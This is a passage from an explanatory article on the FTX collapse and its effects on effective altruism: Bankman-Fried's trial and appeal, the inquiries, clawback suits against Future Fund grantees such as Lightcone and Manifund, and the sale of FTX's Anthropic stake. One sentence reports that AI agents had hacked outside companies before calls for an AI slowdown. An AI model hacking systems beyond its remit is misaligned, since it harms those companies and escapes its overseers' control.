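He soon tweeted that he had thought he was talking to a friend, hadn't meant the messages to be public, and had said some things that were thoughtless or too strong. In later interviews he said he had been talking about things companies do to look good, not about his own giving.

Ellison described Bankman-Fried as a sincere believer in a dangerous version of utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall. She told the jury he thought that maximising utility was all that mattered morally, and that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in that (Fortune, 2023). Katersky (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried didn't think rules applied to him, ex-girlfriend says*, quotes her as saying this made her more willing to lie and steal over time. Ellison was testifying under a cooperation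 agreement, so she had a reason to blame him, but her account fits his messages to Piper quite well. He could have been pretending to respect ordinary moral rules while meaning what he said about doing good.

Bankman-Fried had been open about his attitude to risk. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying the one we have. With some caveats, Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round raises the expected number of Earths by 2%, so someone who cares only about expected value would never stop. After ten rounds the expected number is about 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51 to the tenth power, or roughly 1 in 840.

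A commenter under the resignation letter pointed out a further mistake in applying such reasoning to business. Bankman-Fried seemed to assume that a failed bet leaves an altruist with nothing, when it can leave the world worse off than before. FTX's customers had not agreed to take the risk, and the failure also damaged the causes he meant to help.

### The criminal case

A jury convicted Bankman-Fried in November 2023 on all seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. In March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit about $11 billion.

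On appeal, he mainly argued that he should have been allowed to show that FTX and Alameda had enough assets to repay everyone eventually. Molly White, who writes a technology industry newsletter, notes that some of his investments turned out very well, especially his stake in Anthropic. But in 2025 the Supreme Court had confirmed in *Kousisis* that someone can commit fraud without meaning the victim to lose money. Parker therefore held that Bankman-Fried had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he could return it. The court upheld the conviction and the forfeiture on 12 June 2026. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports that he had applied for a presidential pardon that week.

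On 10 September Bankman-Fried asked the Supreme Court to take the case. According to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*, his petition asks whether juries in trials like his should hear evidence about victims' losses, and whether the forfeiture is constitutional. By early December there were no reports of a decision.

Prosecutors alleged that some customer deposits had gone to charitable contributions, but the jury did not have to decide whether any particular grant came from stolen money. Parker lists political donations, property and investments among the uses of the deposits, and does not mention grants.

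Bankman-Fried wanted to tell the jury that FTX's lawyers had helped set up North Dimension, the Alameda company that paid at least one of the fund's grantees. When questioned without the jury present, he said he couldn't recall discussing the purpose of North Dimension's bank account with them, and admitted they had never told him Alameda could spend customer deposits. If anyone reassured the fund's staff that lawyers had approved the account, that reassurance meant little.

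### The two inquiries

Effective Ventures, the pair of British and American charities that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, hired the law firm Mintz in December 2022 to investigate its relationship with FTX. Mintz interviewed dozens of people and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. A year later, Effective Ventures announced that Mintz had found no evidence that any of the charities' staff, project leaders or trustees knew about the fraud. The finding covers MacAskill and Beckstead, who were both trustees.

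Effective Ventures did not publish the full report, citing confidentiality and legal privilege. The published summary doesn't explain who heard the 2018 warnings, what they did about them, or whether they should have done more. MacAskill and Beckstead had cited this investigation when declining to answer questions about those matters. The summary also came from the organisation under scrutiny, which faced repayment demands from the FTX estate and had good legal reasons to publish as little as possible.

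The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened its own inquiry into the British charity that December. The inquiry examined the risk to the charity's assets, its governance, and whether the trustees were meeting their legal duties. It found that the trustees had acted quickly and diligently to protect the charity after FTX collapsed. The inquiry did not cover the Future Fund, which was a separate body, or how the movement had treated Bankman-Fried's former colleagues.

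### Which reforms happened

Readers made some of the earliest proposals in comments on the resignation letter. They wanted outside investigations of the organisations closest to FTX, background checks on major donors, a newspaper that would investigate the movement, and a prediction market on rumours about its leading figures. The commenter from Lightcone liked the market idea but thought Bankman-Fried could have moved the price with his own money.

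Another suggestion was that grantees publicly state their reservations about a donor when they accept a grant. One reader thought this unrealistic because people who criticise their funders usually lose the funding. The proposer replied that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, had often criticised Open Philanthropy, by far its largest funder, apparently without hurting its chances of further grants.

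Effective Ventures made the largest structural changes. MacAskill and Beckstead left its boards in 2023, and that December it announced that its projects, including the Centre for Effective Altruism, would become independent. This reduced the number of organisations that one small group of trustees controlled, and meant that a legal claim against one project would no longer threaten all the others. A small group within the movement also recommended reforms on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and boards, but organisations were free to ignore them. There was no investigative newspaper and no public inquiry into the movement as a whole. The reforms did more to limit the damage from another bad donor than to ensure that warnings about one would reach the right people.

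### Bankman-Fried in the politics of AI

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development, and the Trump administration responded by attacking effective altruism. The Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, placed organisations linked to the movement in a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Trump called the danger of an AI takeover a hoax.

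Bankman-Fried was useful to this campaign mostly by association. For *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by a Trump political adviser that was circulating in the White House. The adviser blamed effective altruism for building "the AI-doom pipeline" and put Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the movement's foundation. The memo mentioned Bankman-Fried without connecting him to its complaints.

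The conservative commentator Strom (2026) argued in *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI* that Bankman-Fried had led a large early funding round for Anthropic, that the groups now campaigning for AI regulation are a circle of friends from the same movement, and that Bankman-Fried had lobbied for cryptocurrency rules in much the same way.

Strom is right about some of the connections. Bankman-Fried put up most of the money in that round, though his shares carried no votes and the FTX estate has since sold them. Tallinn, who had lent to Alameda, led an earlier round. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic has tried to distance itself from effective altruism, and both Amodeis say they don't belong to it, but the shared history remains. People who hear several organisations make the same case for regulation should know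 whether those organisations share funders and friends.

Some critics of the movement also oppose Trump's side, or argue from quite different premises. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, the philosopher Torres (2026) begins the case against the movement with the fact that it "produced" Bankman-Fried. This criticism has some force, because MacAskill recruited him and the movement's leaders kept promoting him after the warnings.

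It is a very weak criticism of AI safety policy. Whether advanced AI could escape human control depends on facts about AI, which Bankman-Fried's crimes don't change. The September calls for a slowdown came after AI agents had hacked outside companies, and their supporters included Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman as well as Amodei. The comparison with cryptocurrency lobbying is a fair reason to read a proposed rule and check whether it would protect the public or mainly the companies asking for it. FTX is also an awkward example for opponents of regulation, because its customers lost access to their money after relying on a founder's assurances that no outsider had properly checked.

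*How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) presents the attacks as an attempt to discredit wider public worry about AI before it leads to legislation. If that was the aim, the attacks had shown little sign of success by late September. A Politico poll found that 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

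## What happened to the grantees and the money after November 2022

### Grants that never arrived

When the staff resigned, some grantees had received all their money, some had received part of it, and others had been promised money but received none. The fund had committed about $160 million by September 2022 but never published how much it had paid, so there is no reliable total for what grantees lost.

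Later that month, Open Philanthropy opened a special application process for grantees who were still owed money, those who had been paid but wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors, and anyone else whose funding the collapse had disrupted. Applicants' work had to fall within Open Philanthropy's longtermist areas, such as AI risk and biosecurity. The organization hadn't yet decided how to treat people who wanted to return their grants, and told them not to assume it would replace the money.

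The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly gives away Jaan Tallinn's money, directed organisations to its "speculation grants", a fast process in which about 20 volunteers could spend roughly $4 million between them. Nonlinear, a small charity, offered individual grantees bridge funding of under $10,000. These sums could support people for a few months, but only Open Philanthropy could have replaced the Future Fund, and it was becoming more selective. The funding shortage lasted well into 2023. That August the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small AI safety grants, appealed for donations, and Open Philanthropy agreed to add two dollars for every dollar others gave, up to $3.5 million.

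Nobody seems to have counted the AI safety projects that closed or never started. Most of the fund's AI grants were small and went to individuals, who had less to fall back on than organisations did. One grantee had to pay to move back home and start again.

### Why an innocent charity may have to pay

The grantees who had been paid faced a different problem. American bankruptcy law lets an estate recover some gifts even from recipients who did nothing wrong. The reasoning goes like this:

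1. A company that gives money away gets nothing back that its creditors could later claim.
2. If the company is insolvent, meaning that its debts exceed its assets, the gift in effect comes out of its creditors' pockets. The estate can recover it without showing that anyone meant to cheat them.
3. If the company did mean to cheat its creditors, the estate can recover the gift even if the company was solvent.
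4. The estate sues the recipient and shares whatever it recovers among the creditors.

Federal law allows a bankruptcy estate to seek to recover certain transfers made in the two years before the bankruptcy, and the state laws it can also use typically cover four years. The Future Fund made all its grants in 2022, well within both limits.

The main defence is that the recipient acted in good faith and gave something of value in return. This protects a supplier who sold computers to FTX at a fair price. It gives a charity little protection, because research that benefits the world is not usually worth anything to the donor's creditors. Congress also protects many ordinary donations to charity, but only those made by individuals, and FTX and Alameda were companies.

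People who received the money second-hand, for example from a charity that made grants out of its own FTX money, are in a better position. They can keep it if they gave value to whoever paid them, acted in good faith and didn't know the original payment was open to challenge. A researcher who did the agreed work has a much better case under this rule. Grantees paid by the FTX Foundation rather than directly by Alameda could at least try to argue that they were second-hand recipients too.

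The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy to sue, so its deadline was 11 November 2024. A signed agreement to pause the time limit extended that deadline, but a letter demanding repayment did not. Grantees outside the United States could be less sure they were safe after that date, because their own countries' laws might allow more time. One grantee in New Zealand was waiting for a six-year limit to pass but was not very worried.

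The cost of recovering the money probably protected most small grantees better than any legal defence. The estate's senior lawyers charged about $2,000 an hour, so 25 hours of their time would have cost as much as a $50,000 grant. Nearly two thirds of the fund's regrants were for less than $50,000.

### Those who settled or gave money back

Effective Ventures made by far the largest repayment. In December 2023, its American chief executive announced that its two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503 (Robinson, 2023, *EV updates*). Press reports often give $22.5 million, which is the American charity's share. The British charity returned the other $4,246,503, and the Charity Commission's report gives only that figure.

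The total covers everything the charities received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, but the American charity kept about $2.7 million from 2018 and 2019. Oliver Habryka, the head of Lightcone, started a discussion of the court papers in which one commenter thought the estate had a weak claim to the 2018 money. Those payments were more than four years old when FTX failed, and it was much less clear that Alameda had been insolvent when it made them. Effective Ventures probably had no good defence against a claim to the 2022 money.

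Robinson said that the settlement money had come either from FTX originally or from a donor who knew about and supported this use. Habryka guessed that the donor was Open Philanthropy. If he was right, the same funder was replacing grants that had not been paid out and helping to repay those that had, which left it less to spend on new work.

The fund had committed about $29 million to Longview and the Centre for Effective Altruism. But according to the court papers, Effective Ventures, which received money for both, got less than $27 million from FTX in 2022. That total included $2.5 million for the Atlas Fellowship and about $750,000 each for the Long-Term Future Fund and Giving What We Can. Unless Longview received a lot of money another way, several million dollars of the fund's two largest grants were never paid.

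Some grantees gave up their FTX money without being sued. The Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and under control, gave up a $1.25 million grant soon after the collapse. It said the money belonged morally, if perhaps not legally, to FTX's customers or creditors. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports university researchers, negotiated a settlement to return its FTX money and published the outcome for other grantees. One individual grantee, whose grant was too small to be worth suing over, waited until the deadline had passed and then donated all of it to global poverty charities.

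### Lightcone

Lightcone had already spent its grant money or committed it by contract when FTX failed. Much of it was for renovating a former hotel in Berkeley, which Lightcone now runs as a conference venue. The FTX estate sued Lightcone for about $5 million, on the usual ground that FTX's companies had received nothing of equal value in return.

Lightcone's leaders didn't dispute that FTX's customers had been wronged, but they had no money left to return. Lightcone had run out by early 2023, when it had paid the last renovation bills, and it stayed in the red until about the third quarter. It asked its two largest funders for money to give back to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy refused. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to keep Lightcone running and didn't say whether any of it was for a settlement.

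Lightcone eventually settled. According to Austin Chen, the head of Manifund, it returned about $1.7 million, or 40%, of the roughly $4.2 million it had received. He thought legal fees had cost it perhaps another $600,000. By his figures, fighting the claim saved Lightcone about $1.9 million compared with paying in full, but about a quarter of what it spent on the dispute went to lawyers rather than FTX's creditors.

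### Manifund and Caroline Ellison

The estate sued Manifold Markets, the forecasting company Chen co-founded, on 8 November 2024, three days before the deadline. The complaint concerns $508,000, according to OffshoreAlert's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Manifold Markets Inc* (2024). In July 2025 the estate added Manifold for Charity, now called Manifund, as a defendant and raised the claim to at least $1,508,000, according to Piancey's *Manifund hires Caroline Ellison while fighting FTX over $1.5M* (2026).

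Courts may treat a defendant added after a deadline as though it had been named in the original filing, if the claim concerns the same events and the defendant should have known that it was left out only by mistake. The estate is presumably relying on this rule or on an agreement to extend the deadline.

The increase is exactly $1 million, the amount the Future Fund had invested in Manifold Markets. Manifund's part of the dispute is therefore probably the other $500,000, which Chen says was a grant. The money paid for a programme in which successful forecasters on Manifold chose charities to receive donations. The programme ran for about two years and gave away most of the money, including about $61,000 to GiveWell. Chen says that Manifund offered to return the rest.

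Manifund would struggle to pay the rest. It held $6 million to $8 million this autumn, but most of that was in donors' accounts or set aside for particular projects. Chen put its free reserves at about $400,000, enough for three to six months. Chen was also considering a large personal donation to help settle the case.

Manifund was still fighting the suit when it hired Ellison, who had served 11 months of a two-year sentence for her part in the fraud. She began a work trial on 13 July 2026 and became a full-time employee on 10 August. Chen and Carol gave several reasons for hiring her in their September announcement. Chen believed in redemption, felt he owed the Future Fund a debt, and needed capable staff. He said Ellison had already built a tool that found several wrongly recorded transactions, in the tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. Chen had lost money himself as an FTX customer.

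The reaction was mostly hostile. One commenter, Cate Hall, called it "truly terrible judgment" that would hurt other organisations in the movement. Another asked whether Chen had advertised the job or considered anyone else. The most consequential response came from Robinson, who now runs the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wrote that he believed in second chances, but that Ellison had not earned the trust needed to go so quickly from prison for financial crimes to a role with influence over philanthropic money. He said the centre would stop giving Manifund a platform, such as recruiting booths at its events, for the foreseeable future. Toon (2026), in *FTX and Alameda Research still causing the effective altruists problems*, called this a ban, which is a little strong, since the centre does not control whom Manifund hires or who donates to it.

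Chen called the centre's decision "entirely reasonable" and apologised for making its work harder. He had already written on X that the affair might be "lights out for Manifund". Manifund was still operating in November, when its San Francisco venue was due to host a two-day conference. Chen has mentioned $813,000 in funding for the venue. By early December there were no reports that the lawsuit had ended or that Ellison had left.

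Robinson's objection seems right, mainly because Manifund handles other people's charitable donations, and Ellison could have rebuilt her reputation in many jobs that didn't. She was also a donor to the Future Fund, and her conduct at Alameda is probably part of the estate's case, so Manifund hired someone closely tied to a dispute it was still fighting. Chen published Manifund's accounts and code, which makes her work easier to check, but he had at first hidden her identity from the donors she was helping.

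### Should grantees return money they have spent?

The legal deadline didn't settle whether grantees had a moral obligation to return the money. Some people thought it was obvious that everyone should give it all back because it was stolen. One critic accused effective altruists of inventing elaborate reasons to keep it. It is suspicious when people who usually ask others to make sacrifices conclude that they don't have to make one themselves.

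There are better arguments for keeping the money, especially for individuals. The day after the bankruptcy, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that people who had done the work they were paid for had no duty to return their pay. They had given up their time, and often another job. A commenter on *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* accepted this argument for individuals but thought it much weaker for charities. If a fraudster gives a cancer charity $500,000 and the charity spends it on cancer research, the charity has only done what it exists to do, and it is hard to see how it has lost anything.

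In practice, a charity that has already spent a grant can repay it only by cutting future work or asking new donors, who had nothing to do with FTX, to cover the debt. It was also unclear how much of any grant was stolen money, because FTX earned real fees as well as misusing deposits. The estate also looked likely to recover much of the missing money in other ways.

The case for repayment was strongest in late 2022, when customers faced heavy losses and many grantees still had money in the bank. Grantees with unspent money should have kept it for the creditors, and the Alignment Research Center set a good example. The case has weakened since, because the estate has found enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their claims. Manifund's $500,000 would make almost no difference to those customers. According to Law360's *FTX's $1.8B Clawback Suit Against Binance, Zhao Can Proceed*,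 a judge in 2026 let the estate keep pursuing a single payment of $1.76 billion, which is more than 3,000 times Manifund's amount.

### The Anthropic stake

Some of the money for repaying customers came from a $500 million investment in the AI company Anthropic, which Bankman-Fried made through Alameda in late 2021. The investment looked eccentric at the time, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and had not yet released its chatbot, Claude. Alameda got 44.5 million shares, about 13.5% of the company, according to Huxiu's article *史上最遗憾一笔投资* ("The most regrettable investment in history", 2026).

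The estate sold the shares in two batches in 2024 for about $1.34 billion, or $30 a share, more than two and a half times what Alameda had paid. The buyers included Bankman-Fried's former employer Jane Street, an investment vehicle linked to the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala, and the Ford Foundation. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Sam Bankman-Fried’s former employer Jane Street could share in $35 billion windfall*, says at one point that Jane Street bought all the shares, but it bought only some of them.

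Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 and closed that day at $97.17. Basis Desk's *FTX Anthropic Stake Hits Implied $43.3B Post-IPO* (2026) valued FTX's former stake at $43.28 billion, about 32 times what the estate received for it. The figure is correct only if each old share had become ten new ones, which is plausible but which the article does not establish.

Bankman-Fried has criticised the estate for selling, and Anthropic's new valuation makes his claim that FTX could have repaid everyone sound more convincing than it is. Whether a company is solvent depends on what its assets are worth at the time, and nobody in 2022 would have paid for the success Anthropic had four years later. In November 2022, FTX's customer accounts were short by about $8 billion. To cover that shortfall, the Anthropic shares would have had to be worth 16 times what Alameda had paid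 for them a year earlier. Even their 2024 price would have covered only a sixth of it.

FTX also needed cash within days, and nobody can sell a large stake in a private start-up that fast. Ellison testified that Alameda didn't have enough liquid assets to repay its lenders without using customers' money, according to the summary in Sam Bankman-Fried Case Archive's *Caroline Ellison Testimony & Transcripts*. She also said Bankman-Fried chose a balance sheet for the lenders that hid about $10 billion borrowed from customers. The judge stopped the defence from questioning Ellison about Anthropic, according to the archive's *Caroline Ellison — Direct (Part 2)*.

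Solvency mattered to grantees too, because the estate would otherwise have had to prove intent to cheat creditors, which is usually harder.

The sale was reasonable, though extremely expensive in hindsight. The estate's job was to repay people who had already waited more than a year, and holding on would have meant gambling their money on one young company, much as Bankman-Fried had. The estate began paying creditors in February 2025. People with claims of up to $50,000 got about 120% of what they were owed, including interest. By the end of March 2026, American customers with larger claims had received 100% and international ones 96%.

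These percentages use prices from the day FTX went bankrupt, when a bitcoin was worth about $16,900. On 20 November 2026 it was worth about $58,800, even after a steep fall. A customer who had kept one bitcoin on FTX therefore got back its dollar value at the time of the bankruptcy, which was much less than the coin was later worth.

### Another fortune that could fall

AI safety still depends heavily on a few fortunes, which now rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy, both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and many of its employees also plan to donate. Chen has described a "mad rush" in San Francisco to court Anthropic money. He suspects that some large funders, including Longview, need people to choose grants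 more than they need money.

Funders have said much less in public about what they would do if AI shares crashed. The nearest precedent is 2022, when a slump in technology shares shrank Moskovitz's fortune before FTX failed. Open Philanthropy's higher bar for grants affected applicants across the field for at least a year. Small organisations with a few months of reserves, like Manifund, would have little time to adjust.

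A crash in an honest donor's shares would be less damaging than FTX's failure in one important way, because grantees could normally keep what they had already received and no estate would sue them for it. Promised money would still be at risk. A funder can reduce that risk by selling shares before it makes a commitment and holding the cash until the grant is due. It would then miss any further rise in the shares' value, which some donors may find hard to accept after what happened to FTX's Anthropic shares.
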